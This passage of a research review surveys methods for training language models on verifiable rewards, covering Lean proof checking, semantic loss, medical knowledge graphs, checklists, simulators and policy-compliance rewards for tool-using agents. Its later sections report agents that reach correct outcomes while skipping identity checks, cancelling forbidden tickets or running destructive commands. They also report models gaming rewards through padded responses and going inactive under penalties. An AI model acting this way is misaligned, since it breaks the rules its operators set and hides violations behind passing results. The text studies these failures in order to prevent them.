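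On 100 test games, Llama2-7B solved 1% before training, 1% after training with one reward per response, and 26% after training with token rewards. Gemma-2B went from 2% to 1% with the single reward and to 17% with token rewards. The single reward probably didn't help because the models almost never received it. PPO, like methods that compare answers within a group, has little to learn from when nearly every reward is zero. As in chemistry, partial credit might have fixed this without locating each error.

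### Rewards for single steps of a proof

A proof in the proof assistant Lean is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these reports to reward each tactic. In a successful proof, every tactic receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and everything after it receive −0.1, because later steps build on a broken proof.

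The algorithm subtracts the group's average verdict from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the usual group-relative advantage only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the step will do.

Suppose one of four proofs succeeds. The average verdict is 0.25, and the usual advantage is +1.73 for the successful proof and −0.58 for the others. The first token of a faulty tactic then scores −0.58 − 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.93, while the first token of an accepted tactic in a failed proof scores −0.88. The two scores differ by just 0.05, which is the only effect that Lean's report of where the proof went wrong has on the calculation.

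If all four proofs fail, the usual advantage is zero, but the tactics still score −0.05 or −0.1. The model therefore still learns from these groups, but only what to avoid.

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs, on 10,000 problems. The table shows the share of test problems it solved within 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains university mathematics.

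| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Verdict on the whole proof | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Verdict plus tactic rewards, with equal penalties | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Verdict plus tactic rewards, with larger penalties from the first error | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

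The second and last rows use the same model, data and checker, so the difference between them shows the effect of adding tactic rewards. The gain was 1.2 to 1.4 points in three columns, with no gain in the fourth. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 to 1.0 points.

The effect of locating the error is instead the difference between the last row and the third, in which every tactic in a failed proof has the same penalty. On MiniF2F, the version with equal penalties did better with 32 attempts and worse with 64. On ProofNet, locating the error added about 1 point. Kim and Yun report standard deviations as high as 0.8 points, so these differences are too small to show whether locating the error helps. Most of the gain on MiniF2F seems to come from giving extra weight to the first token of each tactic, which doesn't require Lean to locate the error.

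Kim and Yun's experiments also show how a time limit can affect what a model learns. They counted a proof as a failure if Lean needed more than 15 seconds to check it. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because Lean couldn't finish checking even some fairly simple proofs. But 15 seconds gave a better overall balance than 30. They suggest that the 15-second limit taught the model to write shorter proofs, which are less likely to contain a mistake. The rewards work slightly against this, because the tactics in a proof that ran out of time earned 0, which is a little better than the −0.05 or −0.1 for tactics in a proof that Lean rejected.

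Even a proof assistant can attribute a failure to the wrong step. In one failed proof about a function on the whole numbers, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation and then called *omega*, a tactic for simple integer arithmetic. Lean reported an error at *omega* because the tactic can't handle a problem about an unknown function. The nine substitutions were valid, so they received the smaller penalty, although they had brought the proof no closer to the answer.

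## Training on the facts and rules of a domain

Many serious mistakes in medicine or law are mistakes of fact. Catching them requires a domain theory, whereas a program verifier can prove that a function meets its contract without one. Developers can write the theory's rules into the training loss, which then penalizes a model for assigning probability to contradictions. They can also grade the model's answers against the theory and train on the grades, as the RLSF experiments did with a few rules of chemistry.

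### Semantic loss

Language models can contradict themselves on very simple questions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering model called Macaw that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

Semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to outcomes that satisfy a formula. For a yes-or-no question, the probability comes straight from the model, as the chance that its next token is "yes". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "this is a sparrow" and 0.6 to "this is a bird", and the rule is *sparrow → bird*. If the two answers are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

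| Sparrow | Bird | Probability | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

The permitted combinations add up to 0.64, so the loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45.

If training raises "bird" to 0.9, the rule holds with probability 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. If training instead lowers "sparrow" to 0.1, the rule holds with probability 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. So a model can satisfy the rule by lowering the probability of a true statement, and in this example that gives a lower loss.

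Which change training makes depends on where the model starts. In a small training step, the pull on "sparrow" divided by the pull on "bird" is *(1 − P(sparrow)) / P(bird)*, with both measured in log-odds. Here that is 0.1/0.6, so "bird" rises six times as fast as "sparrow" falls, and training goes the right way. If the model had started at 0.6 for "sparrow" and 0.1 for "bird", the ratio would be 4, and training would mostly teach it to deny the sparrow. (In a real model the two answers share weights, so this is only a rough guide.)

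Training therefore tends to change the model's weaker belief. Mousavi and Termehchy mention a similar heuristic for inconsistent databases, which is to prefer the repair that changes the least. Neither method guarantees that what remains is true.

### Why known facts must anchor the training

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, warn that semantic loss can make a model less factual for this reason. To prevent this, they add the known fact to the formula, which becomes *sparrow and (sparrow → bird)*. Only the first row of the table satisfies it, so the loss starts at 0.62. Raising "bird" to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.21, while lowering "sparrow" to 0.1 raises it to 2.81.

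But the anchored loss is −log(0.9 × 0.6), which equals −log 0.9 − log 0.6. This is the loss for ordinary supervised training on two labelled facts, "this is a sparrow" and "this is a bird". A developer could get the same result by having a program apply the rule and then training on its conclusions. If "this is a sparrow" is known to be false, the rule leaves open whether this is a bird, and the loss has no effect on that answer.

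Semantic loss is more useful when the theory leaves several possibilities open. A rule might require that a tumour is either benign or malignant, or that exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" is true. A single label can't express such a rule, but semantic loss can still penalize a model that gives the same answer for both statements about the albatross.

### Compiling formulas into circuits

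Two facts have four combinations of true and false, but the number doubles with each new fact. If each of 20 properties (having feathers, breathing and so on) implies that something is an animal, there are 21 facts and about two million combinations.

Software avoids listing them by compiling the formula into a circuit, a network of ANDs and ORs arranged so that a program can replace every AND with multiplication and every OR with addition. This gives the right probability only if the branches of each AND share no facts, and the branches of each OR cover the same facts and are never true together.

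The sparrow rule shows why the conditions matter. Its obvious form is *not sparrow, or bird*, but adding those probabilities gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, because the sum counts the case "not a sparrow but a bird" twice. The compiled form is *(sparrow and bird) or (not sparrow and (bird or not bird))*, which gives

*0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.64*

With 20 properties, the circuit needs just two main branches. In one, the thing is an animal and the properties can take any values, and in the other, it isn't an animal and all 20 properties are false. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and because it is ordinary arithmetic, the training algorithm can compute how each probability affects the loss.

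Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that compiling one rule into a circuit and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. Their rules were short, though, and the circuits for some formulas grow exponentially.

### Whole sequences of text

Circuits depend on treating the answers as independent, but a language model generates each token based on all the earlier ones. The probability that a certain token comes tenth therefore depends on every possible sequence of nine tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^42 such sequences. A good circuit for the rule doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the model's own probabilities.

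Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, approximate the loss near a sample:

1. The model writes a sequence, such as a completed sudoku grid.
2. At each position, software tries every possible token while keeping the rest of the sequence fixed. The model's scores for these variants show how likely each token is, given all the others.
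3. The software treats the positions as independent and feeds their probabilities into the circuit.
4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the result.

A sudoku grid has 81 cells and nine possible digits per cell, so the software scores 729 variants instead of about 10^77 grids. The loss penalizes only violations close to what the model has just written, so it misses a more distant violation until the model happens to write something near it.

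On sudoku and finding the shortest path across a game map, this loss made the models more accurate and more likely to obey the rules. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a language model with a formula that forbids a list of toxic words. A separate classifier rated the model's text as much less toxic, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The classifier's rating is better evidence than a count of the forbidden words, though the classifier probably reacts to many of the same words.

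The rule still has to be a formula about which tokens appear where, such as a ban on certain words. A rule that a diagnosis must follow from the symptoms doesn't fit that form.

### Training a model not to contradict itself

The main experiments with semantic loss on language models therefore use yes-or-no questions. Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". They trained Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules such as "an albatross is a bird". The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities, and the test set had 12,636 about 85. A program applied 2,224 general rules to the training entities to produce 14,005 specific rules.

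In the hardest test, the model trained on the rules and 796 starting facts but not on the 276 facts that appear only as conclusions. The table gives results on the test set. Consistency is the share of rules whose conclusion the model accepts, counting only rules whose premise it accepts.

| Training | F1 on facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with a solver correcting the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
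| Supervised, starting facts only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, starting facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Supervised, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The semantic loss performed better than the solver ConCoRD, which flips a model's answers until they mostly agree. The semantic loss was also faster on the test questions, taking 2,405 seconds compared with ConCoRD's 3,669.

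The comparison with supervised training on the starting facts makes the LoCo-LM look much better than it should. About 90% of the facts were false, so the supervised model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. It also was not trained on the rules, which are needed to derive the missing conclusions. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the conclusions that a program can derive from the same facts and rules. When trained on just 10% of all the facts, the supervised model was about as accurate as the LoCo-LM, though a little less consistent.

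The next experiment used Llama-2-7B and compared several formulas. "Negation" requires the model to accept either a statement or its negation, but not both. "Implication" is the anchored rule, and "combined" requires both formulas. The average also includes three other measures of consistency.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | F1 on facts | Obeys implications | Obeys negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
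| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| None, with step-by-step prompting | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Supervised | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Semantic loss, negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Semantic loss, implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Semantic loss, combined | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The model trained on implications was almost always right about plain statements, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. For example, it would label both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" as true. None of its training formulas included negation, so the loss never penalized this. Training on the combined formula fixed most of the problem, but F1 on plain facts fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

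The supervised baseline is again suspiciously weak, since it was less accurate than the untrained model despite training on both the starting facts and the conclusions. The combined version also beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, which averaged 0.55, and this is better evidence for the semantic loss.

Calanzone and colleagues say the training didn't harm fluency. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 with the combined formula.

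They also tested whether properties carry over from a class to its members. They trained Llama-2-7B on facts about six broad classes, including dogs, boats and humans, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72. However, the model's score on reasoning backwards, for example from "this is not a mammal" to "this is not a dog", fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

These tests all use short answers in a few prompt formats, and the models are sensitive to the format. A model could therefore pass every test and still contradict itself in an essay.

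### Rewards from a medical knowledge graph

Reinforcement learning can train models on longer answers because it only needs a grade for the finished text. A knowledge graph is a convenient source of grades. It stores each fact as a triple, which is two entities and the relation between them, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. Triples that share an entity form a path, and each triple in the path is a hop.

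In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a graph built from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms. They used a language model to turn paths of one to three hops through the graph into 24,660 multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning. They then trained Qwen3-14B on these questions, using supervised training on 19,660 and then group-relative training on the remaining 5,000.

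The reward has two parts. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The reasoning then earns

*1.2 × (share of the path's entities that it mentions) + 0.3 if it mentions at least two*

with a penalty for repetition. If the path has four entities and the reasoning mentions three, this part is 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2, and a correct answer brings the total to 1.3.

The formula only matches words, though Kansal and Jha describe this as checking the logic of the reasoning. Reasoning that a drug is safe in pregnancy scores the same as reasoning that it is unsafe, as long as both mention the drug and pregnancy.

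A wrong answer that mentions every entity on the path earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 earned by a correct answer that mentions none. Training used only two attempts per question, so a pair like this would make the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Such pairs are probably rare, since it's hard to reason well about a patient without naming any of the relevant entities.

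The test had 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops. The model answered 83.62% correctly, compared with 75.95% for a model that had supervised training on all 24,660 questions. Its advantage grew with path length, to 7.5 points at four hops and 11.1 at five, although neither model had trained on paths that long. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned to combine facts. Most test questions shared at least one triple with the training questions, so it is weaker evidence about facts the model had never seen.

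How much of the gain came from the graph is less clear. Kansal and Jha tried different rewards on an 8-billion-parameter version:

| Reward after supervised training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Right answers only | 79.46% |
| Right answers, with a larger penalty for wrong ones | 79.54% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Path and right answers | 68.03% |
| Path and right answers, with the larger penalty | 82.20% |
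| Path, right answers, similarity to an expert's reasoning, and style | 55.21% |

Rewarding only answers produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best version, so the path reward added 2.7. That figure may overstate the path reward's contribution, because accuracy varied by 14 points between two rewards that differ only in how they treat wrong answers. But the path reward alone worked almost as well as the answer reward alone, even though it never checks the answer.

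The trained model can still reach a correct answer through faulty medical reasoning. In one example, a 17-year-old with cancer needs help to regain muscle, and the correct option is about the danger of anabolic steroids in pregnancy. The model picks that option but wrongly says that the patient is not yet of childbearing age. The path reward cannot penalize that error.

The 14-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025. However, its training included thousands of questions from the same generator and graph as the test questions.

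### Fill-in questions and checklists

Most fields don't have a graph as good as medicine's. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from ordinary text. A language model reads 20 to 40 megabytes of documents about agriculture, law or medicine and extracts entities and relations. Software then picks three linked entities and hides one, and the language model writes a passage with a blank in its place. In one example, the passage describes a nerve disease and the hidden entity is the gene responsible, TRPV4. A program can grade the answer just by comparing names.

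To grade the reasoning as well, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, judges whether the reasoning meets each one. A correct answer earns 6 points, and correct formatting earns up to 0.75. The reasoning earns up to 1 point, in proportion to the criteria it meets, but only if the answer is correct (the "gate"). A correct answer whose reasoning meets five of seven criteria earns up to 7.46 points in total, while a wrong answer whose reasoning meets all seven earns at most 0.75.

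On outside tests, the trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.1% in agriculture, 68.5% in law and 83.0% in medicine, which was 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than with the best rival method of generating questions. These gains are more convincing than those on the medical graph because the tests came from other sources. Outside these domains, the model scored 5.7 points higher than the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of general reasoning tasks but 2.8 points lower on school mathematics.

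Yuan and colleagues tested each part of the reward on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | Agriculture | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and gated checklist | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| Answer only | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
| Answer and checklist, without the gate | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| Checklist only | 43.5% | 36.9% | 66.9% |
| Supervised, on the same questions | 41.4% | 31.0% | 54.1% |

An ungated checklist was worse than no checklist, even though 6 points for a correct answer should easily outweigh 1 point for good reasoning. This is probably because of the groups in which every attempt is wrong. Those groups have almost no effect on training when the checklist is gated, but without the gate, the checklist largely determines which of the wrong answers become more likely.

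Longer responses met more criteria, so when the checklist was the only reward, the model's responses grew until the computers ran out of memory after about 500 steps.

A model can meet some criteria in the printed checklists by repeating the question. For example, the passage about TRPV4 gives the gene's location on chromosome 12 and its role in calcium signalling, and two of the criteria require the reasoning to state those facts. The gate doesn't fix this, but it limits the benefit to correct answers.

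### Scientific models as graders

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used a predictive model to grade answers to questions that knowledge graphs can't grade because nobody has recorded the correct answer. One such question is what happens in a particular kind of cell when a scientist switches off a particular gene. An experiment could answer this, but experiments are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of attempts.

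One study trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether suppressing one gene would change the activity of another. The reward for each answer was the probability assigned to it by a small neural network, which had been trained on experiments in three types of human cell and made predictions for a fourth. On the fourth type, the resulting model did about as well as models trained on real experimental results. It found more of the true effects and had a similar rate of correct "no" answers.

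This method saves running experiments on the new cell type, but the grader still depends on data from the other three. The language model also tends not to learn the grader's uncertainty, because group-relative training rescales the rewards. A "yes" to which the grader assigns a 51% probability can get the same advantage as one to which it assigns 99%. In Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, an account of the same project, the developers acknowledge that training on uncertain outcomes could produce an inaccurate model. They checked for this by comparing their model with other language models, which it outperformed.

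Istrate and colleagues also tried rewards from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. These rewards made the model better at finding true effects but worse at recognising when there was none. Training on the ontology first and on experimental data afterwards corrected this, while the reverse order made the model worse. The better order makes sense because the ontology describes genes in general, while the experiments show what happens in a specific cell.

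Physics offers more reliable graders because its laws are precise enough to simulate. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) presents Sim2Reason, which uses a simulator to generate questions and their answers. Models trained only on these questions improved on several sets of real physics problems, including some from the International Physics Olympiad. It was hard to get good questions, since many of the generated ones were trivial or too hard to solve.

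In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), the model writes programs that solve differential equations, such as those for the flow of heat. The grader runs each program, compares the result with a reference solution, and measures how far the result is from satisfying the equation. The second measure wouldn't be enough alone, because a temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the basic heat equation even if the starting temperature wasn't zero.

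### Cost and reach

Training with semantic loss takes little compute. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor, and each rule required only a few short questions. Reinforcement learning takes more because it has to generate several long answers to every question. Kansal and Jha used eight processors, and training the 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions took about 12 hours when they skipped supervised training. Yuan and colleagues also used eight, plus 282 processor-hours to build the graphs, questions and checklists. Replacing the 72-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so most of those hours are avoidable.

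The path reward costs more, but it can apply to a page of reasoning about a patient, which no one knows how to write as a formula over tokens. It is less precise than the semantic loss, which measures exactly how much probability the model gives to a contradiction if the answers are independent. The path reward can't detect a contradiction at all. For tasks with clear categories and short answers, such as classifying products or diseases, semantic loss or supervised training on derived facts seems the better place to start.

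### Incomplete and wrong theories

No domain theory is complete. A rule missing from the semantic loss has no effect, just as negation had no effect in the model trained on implications. A gap in a knowledge graph can do more harm because the reward may penalize a correct answer. If a doctor could reach the same diagnosis by a route the graph doesn't record, reasoning that follows that route earns less than reasoning that follows the recorded one. Strict name matching can also penalize a correct answer. For example, one of Yuan and colleagues' answers is "gracile nucleus", and a strict comparison would reject its Latin name, "nucleus gracilis".

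Developers can make gaps worse by treating everything absent from the graph as false. The graphs Yuan and colleagues built contained only about two-thirds of the entities in a sample of the source text, as judged by a language model. If developers used statements missing from these graphs as examples of false ones, they would train the model to deny many true facts.

Errors in the theory are worse than gaps because the model learns the errors during training. Two doctoral students checked 200 relations from the graphs and found that 95.5% matched the source text. Each question uses two relations, so around 9% of questions would contain at least one relation that the text doesn't support. The source text can also be wrong, which this check wouldn't detect.

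Some rules have exceptions, such as Calanzone and colleagues' example that birds can fly. Suppose a model correctly gives a probability of 0.95 to "a penguin is a bird" and 0.05 to "a penguin can fly". With the first fact as an anchor, the loss is about 3.05, and training reduces it by teaching the model that penguins can fly. The more firmly the developer anchors the true fact, the more directly the false rule changes the model's answer about flying. Overly strict formulas did the same kind of harm to the classifiers of Bortolotti and colleagues.

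A test built from the same theory, like the one in the medical-graph experiment, would count the penguin's flight as correct.

A solver can find contradictions in the facts and rules before training. If the developer also lists "a penguin cannot fly" as a known fact, no combination of answers satisfies the whole theory, so the theory's probability is zero and the loss is infinite. The solver can identify which facts and rules conflict, but an expert still has to decide which of them to change.

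## Training tool-using agents to follow procedures and policies

An agent that moves money or changes bookings can get the right result in a way that the company using it forbids. For example, if it pays the correct bill without checking the customer's identity, the final balances are the same as if it had checked, so a test of those balances won't detect the violation.

A reward based on that test also gives them the same score. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a payment. Two follow the rules and succeed, one skips the identity check and succeeds, and one fails. With a reward of 1 for success, group-relative training gives the run that skipped the check an advantage of +0.58, the same as the two compliant runs. If skipping the check makes success more likely, training will make the violation more common.

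When an agent breaks a policy, the software often gives no sign of it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, because the rules about which tickets are refundable are in the agent's written instructions. If the agent cancels a ticket that it shouldn't, the tool carries out the call and returns no error. Among the failures of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 78% left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

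Those runs failed the benchmark's final check, but runs that pass can also have faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade three models' runs on τ-bench, the earlier version of the benchmark, for six faults, such as breaking the policy, misstating it or inventing data. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs had at least one. Excluding these runs from the successes lowered GPT-5's own success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%. A manual review of all 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 95% of them.

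These figures overstate how often the agents did something forbidden, because most of the faults were in what the agents told the customer. Actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the faults in the airline runs, which is still common enough that a developer can't assume a successful run followed the policy.

### A score for following the procedure

The AgentLTL compliance score, which Elkoussy and Perez used as half of their training reward, is

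*1 − (weight of the violated constraints) / (weight of all the constraints)*

The constraints come in six layers:

| Layer | Requirement | Weight of each constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent calls the right tool and not the forbidden alternative | 2 |
| Given arguments | Values stated in the task appear in the calls | 1.5 |
| Overall sequence | The calls follow the order of the procedure | 4 |
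| Pairwise order | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Call counts | The agent calls each tool the right number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | Every value is right, including those computed along the way | 1 |

The last layer has a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later value wrong. If the weight were high, an agent that did every step in order could still get a very low score.

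In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tasks, the agent has to fetch a list of three numbers, transform each one with a second tool, and add the results with a third. The task has six constraints, whose weights (in parentheses) total 17. The agent must call the fetching tool (2) and the adding tool (2), fetch before adding (3), and transform before adding (4). The other two constraints are on the number of transformations (3 each). The table shows the scores of four possible attempts.

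| Attempt | Violated weight | Compliance | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every step in order | 0 | 1.00 | Right |
| Adds first, then transforms | 4 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| Transforms only two of the numbers | 6 | 0.65 | Wrong |
| Adds the results itself, without the tool | 9 | 0.47 | Right |

The last attempt has the lowest score even though its answer is right. It omits the final call, which breaks the constraint requiring that call and two others that require something to happen before it. A single omission can therefore lower the score more than a mistake that makes the answer wrong, depending on how many constraints involve the missing step.

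The other half of the training reward corrects this. A right answer adds 0.25, and a wrong one in the correct format adds 0.025. The rest of this half is *0.25 × e^−d*, where *d* is the distance from a reference trace. A missing or extra call adds 1 to the distance, and a call with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. The attempt without the adding tool now earns about 0.58 in total, compared with 0.40 for the attempt that transformed only two numbers.

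### What the AgentLTL training showed

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 short tasks built from 15 patterns. They kept two patterns out of training. In one, the agent repeats a step until a total reaches a target, and in the other, it chooses between two tools at each step. On 39 tasks with these two patterns, the number of correct answers rose from 3 (7.7%) to 18 (46.2%), and average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803.

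In another 39 tasks, the patterns were familiar but the tools had new names, such as "verify_checksum" instead of "tool_a". Correct answers rose by 38 points here too, so the model hadn't just memorised the names. It also improved from 13.3% to 46.7% on a pattern that needs tools absent from training.

Elkoussy and Perez report no ablations that remove one part of the reward at a time, so it is unknown how much of this came from the temporal rules. The answer reward alone might have produced much of the same behaviour, because the tools in these tasks do arithmetic and a step out of order usually gives a wrong number. The distance term also reveals the whole procedure, since it compares each attempt with a correct trace. They had a correct trace for every task, so they could also have tried supervised training, but they report no such comparison.

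They do point out that all three parts of the reward rose together. This is good evidence that the model didn't learn to satisfy the constraints with meaningless traces, but it is little help in determining which part of the reward caused the improvement.

Training also made the model worse at one pattern, a pair of nested loops with a fixed size. The model solved six of seven such tasks before training and one afterwards, while its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez think the untrained model passed with very short traces that never ran the inner loop. That is hard to reconcile with its six correct answers, which depended on results only the tools could supply.

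### Separate rewards for the outcome and the path

In the AgentLTL tasks, following the procedure was usually the best way to get the answer, but this isn't true of many company rules. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers an agent that phones banks and other companies for a customer. The agent must not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who doesn't respond, even though one more call might settle the matter sooner. Li and Shi call such rules outcome-neutral because following them doesn't determine whether the task succeeds.

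The method uses two reward channels. The outcome channel rewards the whole run if the task succeeds. In the path channel, a rule engine checks each action against the state of the system just before it. The engine penalizes violations, such as transferring money before the identity check, and gives credit for meeting requirements, such as carrying out the check. Each penalty or credit applies only to the tokens of the action that caused it. The method rescales the two channels separately before adding them, so that a rare penalty still affects training alongside the outcome rewards.

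Li and Shi justify the second channel with an argument about variance. Group-relative training learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If *O* is the outcome reward, *Φ* is the path score and *β* is its weight, the total reward is *R = O + βΦ*, and its variance within a group is

*Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)*

When every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero and only *β² Var(Φ)* is left, so the outcome reward provides no training signal. This problem is familiar from groups in which every attempt fails, but it matters just as much here when every attempt succeeds. An agent that completes every payment may still skip the identity check half the time, and training on the outcome reward alone can't correct this.

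The formula can be used to tell whether a group of attempts will change the model, but not whether the change will be an improvement. Suppose two attempts skip the check and succeed, while two make the check and fail. If the reward is 1 for success minus 0.5 for a violation, the violating attempts score 0.5 and the compliant ones score 0. These rewards differ, so training changes the model, but it makes the violation more likely. Reversing this while still adding the two terms would require a penalty larger than the reward for success.

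On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. With both channels, models followed all the rules in nearly every run and their success rate stayed high. This held for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real commands on an isolated computer. The path channel penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. The table gives averages over five training runs per method.

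| Measure | Outcome reward only | Outcome and path |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

Violations fell sharply, and the agent clearly hadn't just given up, since it took more productive actions than before. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce the performance of a capable agent. Li and Shi acknowledge this and call testing a more capable model an important next step. Such an agent might also have more to gain from a destructive shortcut.

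Unlike Elkoussy and Perez, they tested their method with parts removed. A penalty without its matching credit or a few initial demonstrations of compliant behaviour didn't reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful.

The demonstrations can be necessary, as one experiment shows. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so it was never rewarded for reading it. Every method that relied only on rewards still had a success rate of zero after training. After a single demonstration, the model solved all the held-out tasks. A bank with an unusual procedure may therefore need to show the agent an example before it can reward the agent for following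 the procedure.

Li and Shi also tried replacing the rule engine with the model's own judgment of whether it had broken a rule. On a set of service tasks, the model caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. But training with these judgments as the penalty left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the rule engine. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false alarms. The comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because task success with the rule engine averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one successful training run out of three would give.

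### How penalties lead to inaction

A model trained only on penalties for breaking rules about its actions can learn to do nothing, because doing nothing never incurs a penalty. Suppose that attempting a payment breaks a rule one time in five, and that the model loses 1 point for each violation. Attempting the payment then scores −0.2 on average, while doing nothing scores 0.

A reward for success can prevent this, but only if the agent succeeds often enough. If success earns 1 point and half the attempts succeed, attempting the payment earns 0.3 points on average. If only a tenth succeed, it earns −0.1, and doing nothing is again the better choice. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks and early in training. On TerminalBench, where about a tenth of attempts succeeded, the credits in the path channel may have helped keep the agent working.

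Li and Shi saw this collapse when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean. They penalized each failed step and gave no reward for finishing the proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting the proof. When they added a reward for progress, one run recovered and the other two stayed at zero.

They saw the same collapse on airline customer-service tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model and generic rules such as confirming before a risky call. Within a few rounds of training, the model stopped making the risky calls. Rules derived from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse but didn't improve on training with the outcome reward alone. In one comparison, the average reward during training reached 0.50 with the outcome reward alone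 and 0.35 with rules about what the policy permits.

That result makes sense because success on the airline benchmark depends largely on whether the agent applied the policy correctly, so an agent that breaks the policy often loses the outcome reward already. The remaining difficulty is working out which permitted change the customer wants, which no general rule can determine.

### Turning a run-time check into a teacher

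Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand, while *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used rules that NOMOS had compiled from written policies. The NOMOS gate blocks forbidden tool calls and normally discards its verdicts, but Yu kept them and trained the agent on them.

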